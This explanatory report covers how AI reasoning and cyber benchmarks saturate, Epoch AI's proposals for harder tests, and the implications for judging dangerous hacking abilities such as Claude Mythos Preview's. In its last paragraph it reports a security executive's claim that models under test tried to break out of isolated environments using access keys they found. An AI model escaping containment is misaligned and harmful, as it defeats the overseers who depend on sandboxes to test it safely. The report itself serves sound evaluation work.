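All these methods get more out of existing tasks. Epoch AI's newsletter *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (May 2026) discusses what to build instead. Tasks in the usual reasoning benchmark are text-only and easy to grade, they take an expert a few hours at most, and human experts do them better than AI. The newsletter argues that this combination is now obsolete and that designers must give up at least one of the four properties.

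Adding images is the easiest change. Epoch AI's staff laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, numbered them, and asked models which step of the manual first used each part. The best models got about 40% right, and people seemed able to do the task in under half an hour. According to the newsletter, visual reasoning will probably improve quickly, so such tests may not stay difficult for long.

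Longer tasks can also keep a benchmark useful for longer, but not always by much. On one test that requires a model to keep track of many connections in a long text, earlier models had scored below 40%, and then Claude Mythos scored 80%. Epoch AI is more hopeful about long series of games, in which a player has to get better with practice. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced a test of this kind called EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game, and reported that models struggled to learn from experience.

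Benchmarks that don't need to be easy to grade can include work that only people can judge. Epoch AI suggests using existing competitions and reviews. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges marked AI solutions by the same rules as the students' solutions. A model could likewise enter a short-story contest or submit an article to a law review. This kind of scoring is slower and less consistent. Each article is only accepted or rejected, and another editor might have decided differently, so it would take many submissions to tell two good models apart.

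The last option is to drop the requirement that people can do the task. FrontierMath: Open Problems consists of math problems that people have tried and failed to solve, but whose solutions a program can check. There is no answer key, so none can leak or contain mistakes. However, nobody knows how hard an unsolved problem is, so if one model solves two problems and another solves three, the extra one may have been slightly or vastly harder than the rest. Epoch AI accepts that such a collection may not give a meaningful success rate and treats each problem as a case study.

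Optimization tasks are better suited to comparing models, because an agent can keep improving its result after beating the best human one. Epoch AI's examples include ALE-Bench, AlgoTune and PostTrainBench (where an agent improves another language model through further training). But there is a limit to how fast a program can run, and once several agents are close to the best possible result, they will tie again.

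### Safety decisions after a test saturates

A small example shows how much a saturated test of dangerous abilities can hide.

Suppose two models have abilities of 3 and 5, and a hacking test has tasks of difficulty −1. The models score 98% and 99.8%, which is almost no difference. But on a dangerous attack of difficulty 6, the first model succeeds 5% of the time and the second 27%. If an attacker can try ten times, with independent results, the chance of at least one success is 38% with the first model and 96% with the second. Passing the test also doesn't rule out the dangerous ability, because models with and without it would both pass.

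By the summer of 2026 this had become a practical problem. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reported in July that models were becoming too capable for tests built from staged hacking challenges and known flaws. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, said its agents had surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. By the end of 2025, the company had concluded that these benchmarks were "totally saturated". Armadin sells automated security testing, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but other evidence supports it.

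Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined a dispute over Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had described the model as a leap in finding and exploiting software flaws, while sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. The results were similar partly because some came from an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5 in ability, and partly because several of the benchmarks used to compare the April version were nearly saturated.

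Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, including newer and harder ones, into a separate index. The April version was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, but direct tests also favoured Mythos Preview. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported that the newer version was the first model to complete both of its simulated networks. It succeeded in three of ten attempts on the harder network, which no other model had completed.

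The index also had to allow for noise ceilings. ExploitGym contains 898 real software flaws that models must use to run their own code on a target. ExploitGym's designers estimate that this is possible for only 60% to 70% of the flaws, so Epoch AI counted 65% as a perfect score.

Epoch AI could not find an unsaturated benchmark for discovering new software flaws, as opposed to exploiting known ones, so it looked at real discoveries instead. Across 21 organizations, reports of serious flaws in May 2026 were 262% above the 2025 level. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in model use to the search, so the increase may reflect more searching as well as a better model. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw. Without a hard test under fixed conditions, Epoch AI could not tell how much better Mythos Preview was at discovering new flaws.

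Only failures on sufficiently hard tasks can support a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and the number of tasks also matters. A model that fails all 40 tasks of a test could still have a success rate of up to about 7%. At that rate, 50 independent attempts would almost certainly include a success. Testers should therefore allow as many attempts, and as good a harness, as a determined attacker would have. When every recent model passes, it is safer to assume that the next danger level may already be within reach, and to keep the safeguards for it in place until results on a harder test justify removing them.

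Newer tests separate the models again. CyScenarioBench, from the testing company Irregular, requires an agent to carry out an attack from start to finish. Claude Mythos 5 completed 36.7% of runs, Mythos Preview 29.2%, Claude Opus 4.8 16.6% and Meta's Muse Spark none. US federal agencies had until 1 August 2026 to set up a classified process for such testing. Slater wants future tests to resemble real company networks and to record how much effort and money an attack takes. Realistic tests are also harder to contain. Slater told Axios that models under test were already trying to break out of their isolated environments, using any access keys they could find.
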